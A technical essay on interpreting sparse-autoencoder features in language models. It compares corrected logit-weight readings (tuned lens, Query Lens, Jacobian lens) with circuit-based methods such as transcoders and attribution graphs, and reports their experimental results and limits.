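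There are reasons to doubt that the tuned lens's correction improves the reading of a single feature. The constant $b_\ell$ is the same for every feature in a layer, so including it shifts all of their lists towards the same tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that in roughly the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix hardly differed from the identity and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant. Without the constant, the corrected list for a decoder direction in those layers would be almost the same as the uncorrected one.

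The training objective also rewards a map for guessing the answer early. One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts has the answer "red", which the model reaches through the intermediate step of Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" as its top token from 38% of the way through the network, earlier than the logit lens or their own method. The early prediction is correct, but it hides the intermediate step, and a feature's role may lie in such a step.

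### Query Lens: following a feature through the later layers

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, compute the correction from the model's own derivatives instead of training it. Their method uses Jacobians, matrices that record how fast each entry of a component's output changes as each entry of its input changes. Write $D_k$ for the Jacobian of later component $k$, where every layer contributes two components, attention and the MLP. If a small change $u$ arrives at component $k$, the residual stream carries $u$ forward and the component adds its response, so $u + D_k u$ comes out. Passing a decoder direction through all $n$ later components gives the corrected weights

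$$W_U\,(I + D_n)\cdots(I + D_2)(I + D_1)\,d .$$

With two later components, the product expands to $I + D_1 + D_2 + D_2 D_1$. The identity term gives the ordinary logit weights. $D_1$ and $D_2$ add each component's response to the feature itself, and $D_2 D_1$ adds the second component's response to the first one's response. Every further component doubles the number of terms, so a feature with ten layers (twenty components) after it reaches the output by $2^{20}$ routes, about a million. Starting with $d$ and adding each component's response to the running vector in turn gives the sum over all routes without listing them, and takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass through those layers.

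The Jacobians depend on the text the model is processing. Lee and colleagues computed them on about 33,000 tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection, and produced one list per feature.

Lee and colleagues also apply the method to the encoder direction, working backwards from the feature to the input. They calculate which change to the current token's embedding would most increase the feature's value, then find the replacement token that would come closest to making that change. They use the feature's value before the threshold that keeps it sparse, because after the threshold an inactive feature has a derivative of zero, which can't show what would activate it.

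#### How much the correction improves the lists

To test the decoder reading, Lee and colleagues steered with each feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They found the 25 tokens that steering moved furthest up the ranking of possible next tokens, and counted how many were also on the feature's list of 25. In a separate test, the language model GPT-5-nano rated each list from 0 to 10 for how closely it kept to a single theme.

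| Model | Promoted tokens found, logit weights | Promoted tokens found, Query Lens | Coherence, logit weights | Coherence, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 4.87 | 5.95 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 4.10 | 5.34 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 4.58 | 5.30 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 5.06 | 6.96 |

The correction helps in all four models, though the 95% confidence intervals of the first two columns overlap for Gemma-3-1B and Qwen. The absolute scores are low. Even at the best score, 15.2%, a list contained only about four of the 25 tokens that steering promoted.

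The scoring rule may be partly responsible. It counts places gained in the ranking, as a share of the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token that rises from tenth place to first gains less than 0.02 percentage points, while one that rises from 25,000th to 5,000th gains 40. The test therefore mostly measures changes in tokens that were unlikely to begin with and may have stayed unlikely, so it is a poor guide to whether a feature changes the text the model produces.

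The token-change method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, which holds the feature at a high value and runs the whole model, came close to Query Lens. At the best of three strengths, it found between 8.4% and 13.6% of the promoted tokens, depending on the model. The tuned lens did slightly worse than plain logit weights in all four models. Lee and colleagues suggest that a map trained on full residual vectors, which mix many features, doesn't carry over to a single decoder direction.

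The gains were much larger on the input side, where the test measured how many of the tokens on which a feature was most active appeared on its encoder list. Multiplying the encoder direction directly by the input embeddings found 7.8% of these tokens in GPT-2 small and under 2% in the other three models. Query Lens found 39.3% in GPT-2 small and between 14.1% and 21.8% in the others. But the corrected decoder lists also matched these input tokens more often than logit weights did, at 26.4% against 11.7% in GPT-2 small. A corrected decoder list may therefore still show the word a feature detects.

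Feature 4209 at layer 0 of GPT-2 small illustrates the possible improvement. Its highest logit weights are on tokens with no common theme, such as "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and a row of ">" signs, although "biologist" and "ecology" are also among them. Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation", "forests", "WWF" and "zoo", and the coherence rating rises from 3 to 9. Coherence alone doesn't show that the new list is right, because a faulty correction that pushed every direction towards forest words would also score well. Steering is better evidence. For another feature in the same model, the corrected list contains "Linux", "FreeBSD" and "crypto", and Lee and colleagues show steered continuations about "the crypto game market" and "Linux tools". They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples show that the method can work but not how often it does.

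#### Where the correction stops helping

The scores depend strongly on layer depth, which the averages obscure. Lee and colleagues took 100 features at each of four layers of Gemma-3-1B and compared logit weights with the full correction and with a first-order version, $I + \sum_k D_k$, which leaves out components' responses to other components' responses.

| Layer | Logit weights | First-order correction | Full correction | Relative variance of the full correction |
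|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

At layers 7 and 13, the correction finds far more of the promoted tokens than the plain logit weights do. At layer 22, the plain weights do best, and each added piece of the correction makes the list worse. Lee and colleagues explain this difference using the last column, which measures how much the corrected vector varies between texts (0 means not at all, and values near 1 mean very strongly). Every indirect route adds some of this variation, but the routes carry enough of the feature's effect to be worth including only at layers far from the output.

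This also helps reconcile the results with the near tie that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found between logit weights and token change. An average over all layers includes the late ones, where there is little to correct. The case for correcting the reading is strongest in the first half of the network, but even there the corrected lists contain only one or two of the 25 promoted tokens.

#### Does each layer read a feature in its own way?

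In the first-order version, the feature adds a vector $d$ to the residual stream, and each later layer $k$ responds with $D_k d$. Lee and colleagues noticed that different layers respond very differently to the same feature. They propose the Subspace Channel Hypothesis, under which each layer reads features only through its own low-dimensional part of the residual stream, called its channel.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea in GPT-2 small by taking 1,000 features from each source layer and computing how every later layer responded to them. For each of the 66 pairs of layers, they fitted a linear map from decoder directions to responses, and limited its output to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. On held-out features, the maps accounted for 57% of the squared size of the responses. They then compared the maps' column spaces on a scale where identical subspaces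 score 1 and two random subspaces of this size would score about 0.08. The average overlap was 0.57 between maps that ended at the same layer and 0.15 between maps that ended at different layers.

The result is clear, but it supports a slightly different claim from the hypothesis. In a map $r \approx W d$, the column space of $W$ contains the responses, and the row space determines which parts of $d$ affect them. A large overlap between column spaces shows that a layer writes its responses into much the same subspace wherever the feature came from. Showing that the layer also reads through a fixed channel would require comparing the row spaces. If the hypothesis holds, two features with similar decoder directions could still have different roles, because a small difference between those directions might fall inside one layer's channel.

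### The Jacobian lens: one matrix for each layer

Gurnee and colleagues average the derivatives first and so obtain a single fixed matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles training data. The Jacobian lens multiplies a vector by $J_\ell$, then applies the normalisation and the unembedding.

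The corrected logit weights for a decoder direction $d$ are $W_U J_\ell\, d$, which equal the ordinary logit weights when $J_\ell$ is the identity. Once $J_\ell$ is known for a layer, correcting the token lists for all of that layer's features takes one extra matrix multiplication.

Because the Jacobian lens's average includes later positions, its corrected list shows what a feature inclines the model to write later in the text as well as next. The list can therefore differ from the feature's effect on the next token without being wrong.

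#### How it compares with the logit lens

Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens mainly to read whole activations. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the lens's direction for "spider" with its direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that matched the swapped-in word 70% of the time.

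The Jacobian lens found the hidden step more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts for which that step was known in advance. The margin was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. On the prompt about Mars, the logit lens also showed "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers, but in the first 58% of the network it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea", while the Jacobian lens already showed "color" there. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction for the same word.

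The ranking reverses for next-token prediction, where the Jacobian lens does worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want to see the model's intermediate steps rather than its answer. When used to label a feature, the corrected token list therefore describes what the feature makes available to later computation, and only sometimes predicts the next word.

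As with Query Lens, the benefit of the Jacobian lens depends on depth. In the last few layers it nearly coincides with the logit lens, which Gurnee and colleagues still call very useful in practice. In roughly the first third of the model, its lists are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers have no content that the model could put into words or whether the average derivative misses that content. Either way, the correction gives no usable label for early features in the models they studied.

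#### What it shows about SAE features

The lens's success on whole activations is only indirect evidence that it works on single features, because its reading of an activation can make sense even when its readings of many of the active features don't. Before normalisation the lens is linear, so its reading of an activation is the sum of its readings of all active features, each multiplied by that feature's activation, plus its reading of the SAE's reconstruction error.

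Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to SAE decoder directions. They ranked the directions by a kurtosis score, which is high when a direction aligns strongly with the directions the lens associates with particular tokens. Then they measured how strongly the next MLP layer responds to each direction, compared with a random one. The highest-scoring features produced by far the strongest responses, while the lower half produced responses close to those for random directions. Later layers thus seem to make particular use of features with sharply peaked corrected token lists, which suggests that the peaks are meaningful.

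The same analysis shows the limits of a corrected reading. Only a small fraction of SAE features aligned with the lens's token directions, and the rest were mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. These may have real and regular effects on the output, but a list of ten tokens would be the wrong way to describe them, even with a better matrix.

### Small changes and large ones

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature's activation, whereas ablation and steering make large changes. In the version of the toy model where the component on axis 1 passes on only what exceeds 0.5, the feature on its own adds 0.5 to "stop". The derivative at that point is 3.0, because the component is already past its threshold and responds fully to any further increase. When the feature is inactive, the derivative is 0, so neither derivative matches the 0.5 that ablation would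 measure.

Averaging goes some way towards answering this objection. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat everything after layer $\ell$ as a function $f$ from an activation $h$ to the average final vector at that position and all later ones. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \operatorname{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\operatorname{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

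The left side is the average of the local derivatives. The right side is the matrix of the least-squares linear fit to $f$ over the whole distribution. So the average of the local derivatives can describe even large changes as well as any single matrix could.

Two errors remain. No matrix can reproduce the curvature of $f$, and if the activations aren't Gaussian, the average derivative is no longer the best fit. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. They suggest that these errors explain the noisy readings at early layers, which would mean the noise comes from the lens rather than the model.

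Their derivation is stronger than their check of it. They add the squared error in the predicted vectors to the squared difference between two matrices, but these quantities have different units, and they would first have to weight the second by the covariance of the activations. The Gaussian assumption also fits badly with the reason for using SAEs. A feature that is zero on most text and large on a little of it makes the activations distinctly non-Gaussian along its direction. The equation may therefore be least accurate for the directions that someone labeling features wants to read.

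The experiments with Query Lens are somewhat reassuring, since its derivatives matched the effects of steering at least as well as token change did in all four models. But Lee and colleagues set the steering strength so that the next-token distribution changed by a fixed, fairly small amount, so the experiments don't establish how well the corrected lists predict the effects of much stronger steering.

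### What averaging leaves out

In the toy model with a threshold, suppose other features push axis 1 past 0.5 in one text out of five. A small increase in the feature's activation then raises "stop" at a rate of 3.0 in those texts and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.6. The corrected list still ranks "stop" above "red", which has a weight of 0.08. That ranking is right in general, but no text has a rate of 0.6 for "stop". Averaging can also cancel out an effect. If a feature raises a token's logit by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its corrected weight for that token is 0.

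Gurnee and colleagues average the derivatives across prompts to isolate the model's general disposition to say a word. The derivatives from a single prompt also reflect how the model is using the concept in that prompt. Averaging suits feature labels too, because a label should describe what a feature does across many texts.

A feature's corrected vectors may have little in common across texts. At layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B, the relative variance of the full correction was 0.89. By the definition Lee and colleagues use, the average vector therefore accounts for only 11% of the mean squared size of the corrected vectors, and differences between contexts account for the other 89%. Although the average captures only a small part of what the later layers do with a feature, it is still useful at this layer, where the pooled list identified more than four times as many promoted tokens as the logit weights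 did.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average $J_\ell$ because their derivatives are much larger than the rest. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or to its close neighbours. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised their score for how widely the lens shows a hidden step from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks, but keeping only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5. They describe the work as unfinished, and two-step questions did slightly worse after filtering. Still, the results suggest that much of the average is noise for this purpose, and that the usual matrix is not the best one available.

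### Concepts without a token, and the choice of texts

However good the matrix is, the unembedding has one row per token, so the list can only name concepts that a single token can express. Gurnee and colleagues' lens shows a prompt injection (text planted to override a model's instructions) as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and blackmail as the fragment "black". A reader has to put the pieces together, and may not recognise them if they belong to different concepts.

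Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would appear, averaged the model's activations at that point, and computed the direction that best separates that word's passages from the others. The template lens shows "blackmail" as a whole word, and "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens shows only "phot". On 126 prompts with a hidden step of one to four tokens, the template lens performed roughly the same at every length, while the Jacobian lens did sharply worse as the words got longer. But the template lens has some of the tuned lens's faults, such as skipping ahead to the answer, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

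The choice of text could also affect the lists, though the evidence here mostly favours the corrected readings. Lee and colleagues repeated their calculation for GPT-2 small on three separate samples from The Pile, and on average 89% of the tokens on any of a feature's three lists were on all three. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as ten prompts, and using 1,000 improved it only modestly. Leaving out the first tokens of each prompt, or positions just before punctuation, did not meaningfully improve it.

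Agreement between the three samples is weak evidence that a feature does the same thing everywhere, because even a quantity that varies wildly from token to token will have a stable mean over 33,000 tokens. The samples also came from the same collection. A feature that is active almost only in legal citations, for example, would get a list based largely on how later layers process news, code and conversation. Recomputing the derivatives on passages where the feature is active would give a list that describes its role in those passages more closely. But each feature would then need its own calculation, whereas the Jacobian lens takes little compute because it uses a single matrix for every feature.

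## The case for relying on interventions and circuits instead

People who prefer interventions and circuits think a feature's role is its place in a computation. They therefore consider a list of tokens the wrong kind of answer, even after correcting the logit weights changes which tokens are on it. Two features with the same top tokens can have different places in the computation, and some features may have a clear place but no tokens that describe it.

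A well-studied task shows how this can happen. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced how the model does this. Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and its position. Later heads, called name movers, use this information to avoid attending to the repeated name, so they copy the other name to the output.

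A feature in the middle of this circuit might represent "John is the repeated name". If its top tokens were forms of "John", they would be the name that the feature helps the model avoid. An averaged correction could move "John" down the list, but it couldn't show which name the feature raises, because that name is "Mary" in this sentence and changes with the sentence. No token would describe a feature that represents only the position of the repeated name.

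### A known circuit as an answer key

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this circuit as an answer key for SAE features. They described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. From these labels they computed a supervised dictionary, whose vectors stand for known attribute values, and confirmed that it could reconstruct, control and explain the model's behaviour on the task. Then they put SAEs through the same three tests:

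- For reconstruction, they replaced activations in the circuit with the SAE's version of them and measured how well the model still preferred the right name. They also removed the SAE's version and measured how much of the preference disappeared.
- For control, they searched for a small set of features to change so that the model would behave as if the prompt had contained, say, a different name. The search ignored what the features seemed to mean.
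- For interpretation, they checked whether the prompts that activate a feature share a simple property, such as "the other name is Mary".

The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task, but changing them controlled the model less well than changing the supervised ones. SAEs trained only on prompts for this task allowed edits with fewer changed features than SAEs trained on general text, but both kinds worked less well than the supervised dictionary. So a label can fit the inputs that activate a feature and still be a poor guide to the effect of changing the feature. However, the labels in this test came from activations, so the result doesn't directly measure how often logit weights are misleading.

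Comparison with the answer key also showed that when two relevant attributes differed even slightly in size, the SAEs trained on the task tended to learn only the larger one. They also tended to split a yes-or-no attribute into many features without a clear meaning. Reading token lists one feature at a time wouldn't reveal either problem.

An answer key like this contains attributes that people chose, and it exists only where someone has already worked out the circuit. For most features, researchers have to find the circuit first, and there are three main ways to do so.

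### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) work with SAE features directly. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model. Their method starts from a pair of inputs and a number $m$ that measures the behaviour to explain. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", $m$ could be the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is".

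They run the model on both inputs and record each feature's activation, $a_{\text{clean}}$ on the first and $a_{\text{patch}}$ on the second. A feature's effect is the change in $m$ when one runs the first input but sets that feature to its value from the second. Measuring this for every feature would take a separate run each time, so they estimate it from the gradient:

$$m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

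This estimate, known as attribution patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all features at once. Marks and colleagues call the left side an indirect effect because it is the part of the input's influence that passes through the feature. By the definitions used for logit weights, it is the feature's total effect, which includes the direct path to the output.

Like the corrected readings, the gradient can be inaccurate for a large change. In the toy model with a threshold, it gives an estimate that ablation will lower "stop" by 3.0, when the actual drop is 0.5. Marks and colleagues therefore use an estimate that takes more compute, averaging the gradients at ten evenly spaced points between the two activations. Only one of those points is above the threshold in the toy model, so the estimated drop is 0.3, much closer to the actual one. In Pythia-70M, the single-gradient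 estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

They then keep the features with large estimated effects and estimate the links between them in a similar way. The SAE's reconstruction error is its own node in the graph, so the features and errors together add up to the real activations.

#### What the circuits explained

Marks and colleagues tested the method on agreement between subjects and verbs. They held everything outside a circuit $C$ at its average value and computed the circuit's faithfulness,

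$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything held at its average. Counting from layer 2 onwards, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 individual neurons were needed for half of it. The comparison flatters the features somewhat, because a single error node can contain a great deal of information that no one has interpreted.

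In sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to match the verb to "athlete" and ignore "managers". The circuit has two routes. In the first, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. The second starts the same way, but uses features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. A token list might describe the features that promote verb forms accurately, but it would describe the features that detect these openings poorly, because they contribute by moving information about the subject to where the model needs it. The circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

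An experiment by Marks and colleagues also suggests that people can judge features well in this setting. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. If the person had badly misjudged what those features contributed, removing them shouldn't have worked this well.

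### Transcoders and the blind test

The links in a sparse feature circuit depend on the inputs used to find it. There is usually at least one MLP between two SAE features, and the first feature's effect on the second depends on what else is passing through that MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that an experiment on one input may therefore show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same.

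Their answer is to replace the MLP with a transcoder. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes in the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. The nonlinear step then sits inside each feature, and everything between one transcoder feature and the next is addition, apart from attention and normalisation. If feature $i$ in an earlier layer has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder direction $e_j$, the contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is

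$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is a fixed virtual weight, like a logit weight except that it connects to another feature instead of a token. Dunefsky and colleagues extend the formula to links through an attention head, using the head's weights and how strongly it attends from one token to the other.

To find out what activates a feature, researchers work backward from it, keeping the earlier features that contribute most and repeating the process for each of those. For features in the first layer, they multiply the encoder direction by the token embeddings to see which input tokens would activate them. The highest-scoring tokens for one such feature include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames.

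#### Inferring a role without seeing the text

Researchers can easily find a circuit that confirms what they already believe about a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues guarded against this with blind case studies. They picked features at random from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what each one was for using activations, weights and token positions, without reading any text that activated it.

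For feature 355, they chose one of the inputs that activated it most and traced the activation back. At the current token, the main contributions came from first-layer features for semicolons. One token earlier was a feature for years such as 1973 and 1966, and one token before that was a feature activated by both Eastern European and English surnames. An opening bracket appeared six tokens before the semicolon. A second input gave a similar pattern, along with a feature linked to "Accessed", "Retrieved" and "Springer". They guessed that feature 355 is active on semicolons inside academic citations. They then looked at the texts, and the top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

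This is good evidence that the links through weights are real, because nothing in the procedure gave Dunefsky and colleagues the answer in advance. One could object that the test is less blind than it sounds, because first-layer features nearly spell out the tokens. In six of the studies, the researchers also did not use any information about which first-layer features were active on the input. The larger limitation for judging token lists is that they correctly predicted when feature 355 is active, but not what it does to the model's output.

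#### When the output side agrees, and when it doesn't

In another study, Dunefsky and colleagues did look at outputs. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. They examined transcoder features in the eleventh layer, the model's second-to-last. The three features whose activations varied most across such prompts each activate on certain years and directly promote the years just after them. A list of the tokens they promote, read with the task in mind, would describe these features well, which fits the better record of logit weights near the output.

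A fourth feature is harder to explain. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable features in that layer and added them back in order. With fewer than 24, the features did better than the same number of neurons, but performance dropped sharply when this feature, the 24th, was added. Its direct effect is nearly flat across all two-digit numbers, and they suggest that this might be why it hurts performance. But a perfectly equal boost to every year wouldn't change the odds between any two of them, so it shouldn't make the model worse at distinguishing later years from earlier ones. The harm must come from small departures from equality, from normalisation, or from what the last layer does with the feature. The direct effect alone isn't enough to determine which, even this close to the output.

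#### Links that exist only on paper

Connections computed from weights also have a problem that logit weights share. Two features can have a large dot product and never be active together, in which case the connection never affects anything. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found many such connections for a feature that promotes the names of games: several of its strongest links were to features with no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by multiplying each weight $V_{ij}$ between a source feature $i$ and a target feature $j$ by how active the source is when the target is active:

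$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

Weighting links by how often their features are active together removes links between features that never co-occur, but it can also rank a very weak link highly just because its features often co-occur. A circuit drawn from weights alone therefore shows possible connections, and researchers still have to find out which ones matter on real text.

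### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues combine transcoders with graphs that each cover a single prompt. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To build an attribution graph for a prompt, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features and add the remaining error, so that all activations and the final output match the original exactly. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input, before its threshold is applied, is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and errors. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph, with a value equal to the source's activation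 multiplied by the summed weight of all linear paths to the target.

The full graph can have millions of edges, so they keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. Influence counts routes of every length. They take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The influence of every node on every other is then

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

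Suppose a feature directly supplies 0.1 of a token's input. It also supplies half the input of an intermediate feature, which in turn supplies 0.6 of the token's input. The first feature's total influence on the token is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.4$, so judging it by direct edges alone would miss three quarters of its influence.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence or direct edges better predict what happens in the original model by ablating features and measuring how much the output distribution changed. Influence predicted the change significantly better than direct edges or the feature's activation did. This matters for token lists because a logit weight includes even less than a direct edge to a token. The direct edge also accounts for routes through attention heads and the feature's activation on the prompt, but it predicted the change less well than influence because it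 leaves out routes through other features.

### How the model gets from Dallas to Austin

The best-known of these graphs comes from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It covers a prompt that breaks off just before naming the capital of the state where Dallas is, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fills in "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

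The researchers grouped features with related meanings and found two kinds of route to the answer in the graph. On the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capitals groups both feed a group that promotes "Austin". Shortcuts also run from Dallas towards the answer without passing through Texas.

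#### Testing the Texas step

Lindsey and colleagues settled their feature labels and groups before running any interventions. They then set each group of features in the original model to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and the group that promotes "Austin", but hardly affected the group for capitals in general. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the group for capitals in general and the "Austin" group, but left the Texas group largely unchanged.

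Suppressing the Dallas group made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the group for capitals made it give completions that weren't capitals.

The most convincing test swapped one state for another. On a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the researchers found the corresponding California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model relying only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin shouldn't have given this answer. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some required stronger activation.

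If the top tokens for one of the Texas features were forms of "Texas", they would correctly name the concept, but not the word the feature helps the model write here. If they included "Austin", they would match the answer to this prompt, but the feature contributes only the state. The request for a capital comes through a separate path in the circuit. A question about the largest city in Texas should use the same information about the state to reach a different answer. The Texas features supply the state to later steps in the computation, and one can see that only by tracing what they affect.

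#### Blocking the later step

Interventions can also show which later layers a feature's effect depends on. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the start of an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Analytics" affect this answer mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, which promote a word with A in the right place and then "DAG" itself.

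They suppressed the "Analytics" features over a range of layers while preventing the MLPs inside that range from reacting. As the range extends towards the output, the effect on "DAG" should level off before layer 13 and then shrink. They attribute the decrease to later features no longer being able to respond. Preventing the MLPs from reacting is the equivalent, in a real model, of holding the component on axis 1 fixed in the toy example. It separates the direct effect from the effect that runs through later features.

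#### The right word in the wrong place

A feature's token list can also include the right word but be misleading about where in the text the feature affects the output. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features activated others at the end of the line, which then promoted "rabbit".

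When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. A list of promoted tokens headed by "rabbit" would suggest that the feature makes "rabbit" the next word, but in this poem the model uses it to plan a word that comes several tokens later. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined, so the model may also have other ways to write a rhyme.

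### How much the graphs leave out

These cases show what a good circuit can add, but they are a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Graphs also take a long time to understand. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes several days of annotating activations from the Dallas graph by hand, and proposes running related prompts through such graphs to see which features respond.

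A more basic difficulty with using circuits as the standard for token lists is that some of the labels in a circuit depend on those lists. Ameisen and colleagues label a late feature such as "say DAG" by the token it promotes, and label others by a mixture of activating texts, top tokens and connections. This isn't circular as long as the intervention could have shown the label to be wrong. For example, the label "say a capital" would have failed if the model had kept naming capitals after those features were suppressed. But circuit analysis still builds on token lists in the last layers, where they work best, so anyone who relies on it can't dismiss the lists as worthless.

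#### Errors and frozen attention

A transcoder or SAE also reproduces only part of the original computation. Marks and colleagues' SAEs left 1–15% of the variance in activations unexplained, and removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits. For the largest cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error nodes account for this missing part in the graph, but no one can say what they represent, and they have no inputs, so nothing can be traced back past them.

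When the 18-layer model runs on transcoder features without the errors added back, its top token matches the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The original model answered all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so they exclude the easiest cases. Adding the errors back makes the output match perfectly by construction, so that match doesn't show that the replacement reaches the output in the same way.

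Freezing attention leaves a different gap, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. In the acronym example, the word "National" hardly influences the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by affecting where other tokens attend. An attribution graph with frozen attention would also miss the role of the attention-routing features that Liu and Deng described, so it can't be the standard for checking those features. Interventions can still detect their effects, provided the experimenter lets attention respond.

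#### Does the replacement work like the original?

To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original model and the replacement model and compared the results. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew significantly over further layers, and were worse for the size of the response than for its direction. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first in the original model. The graphs are thus a good guide to which features affect which, but a much poorer guide to the exact size of those effects, especially many layers downstream.

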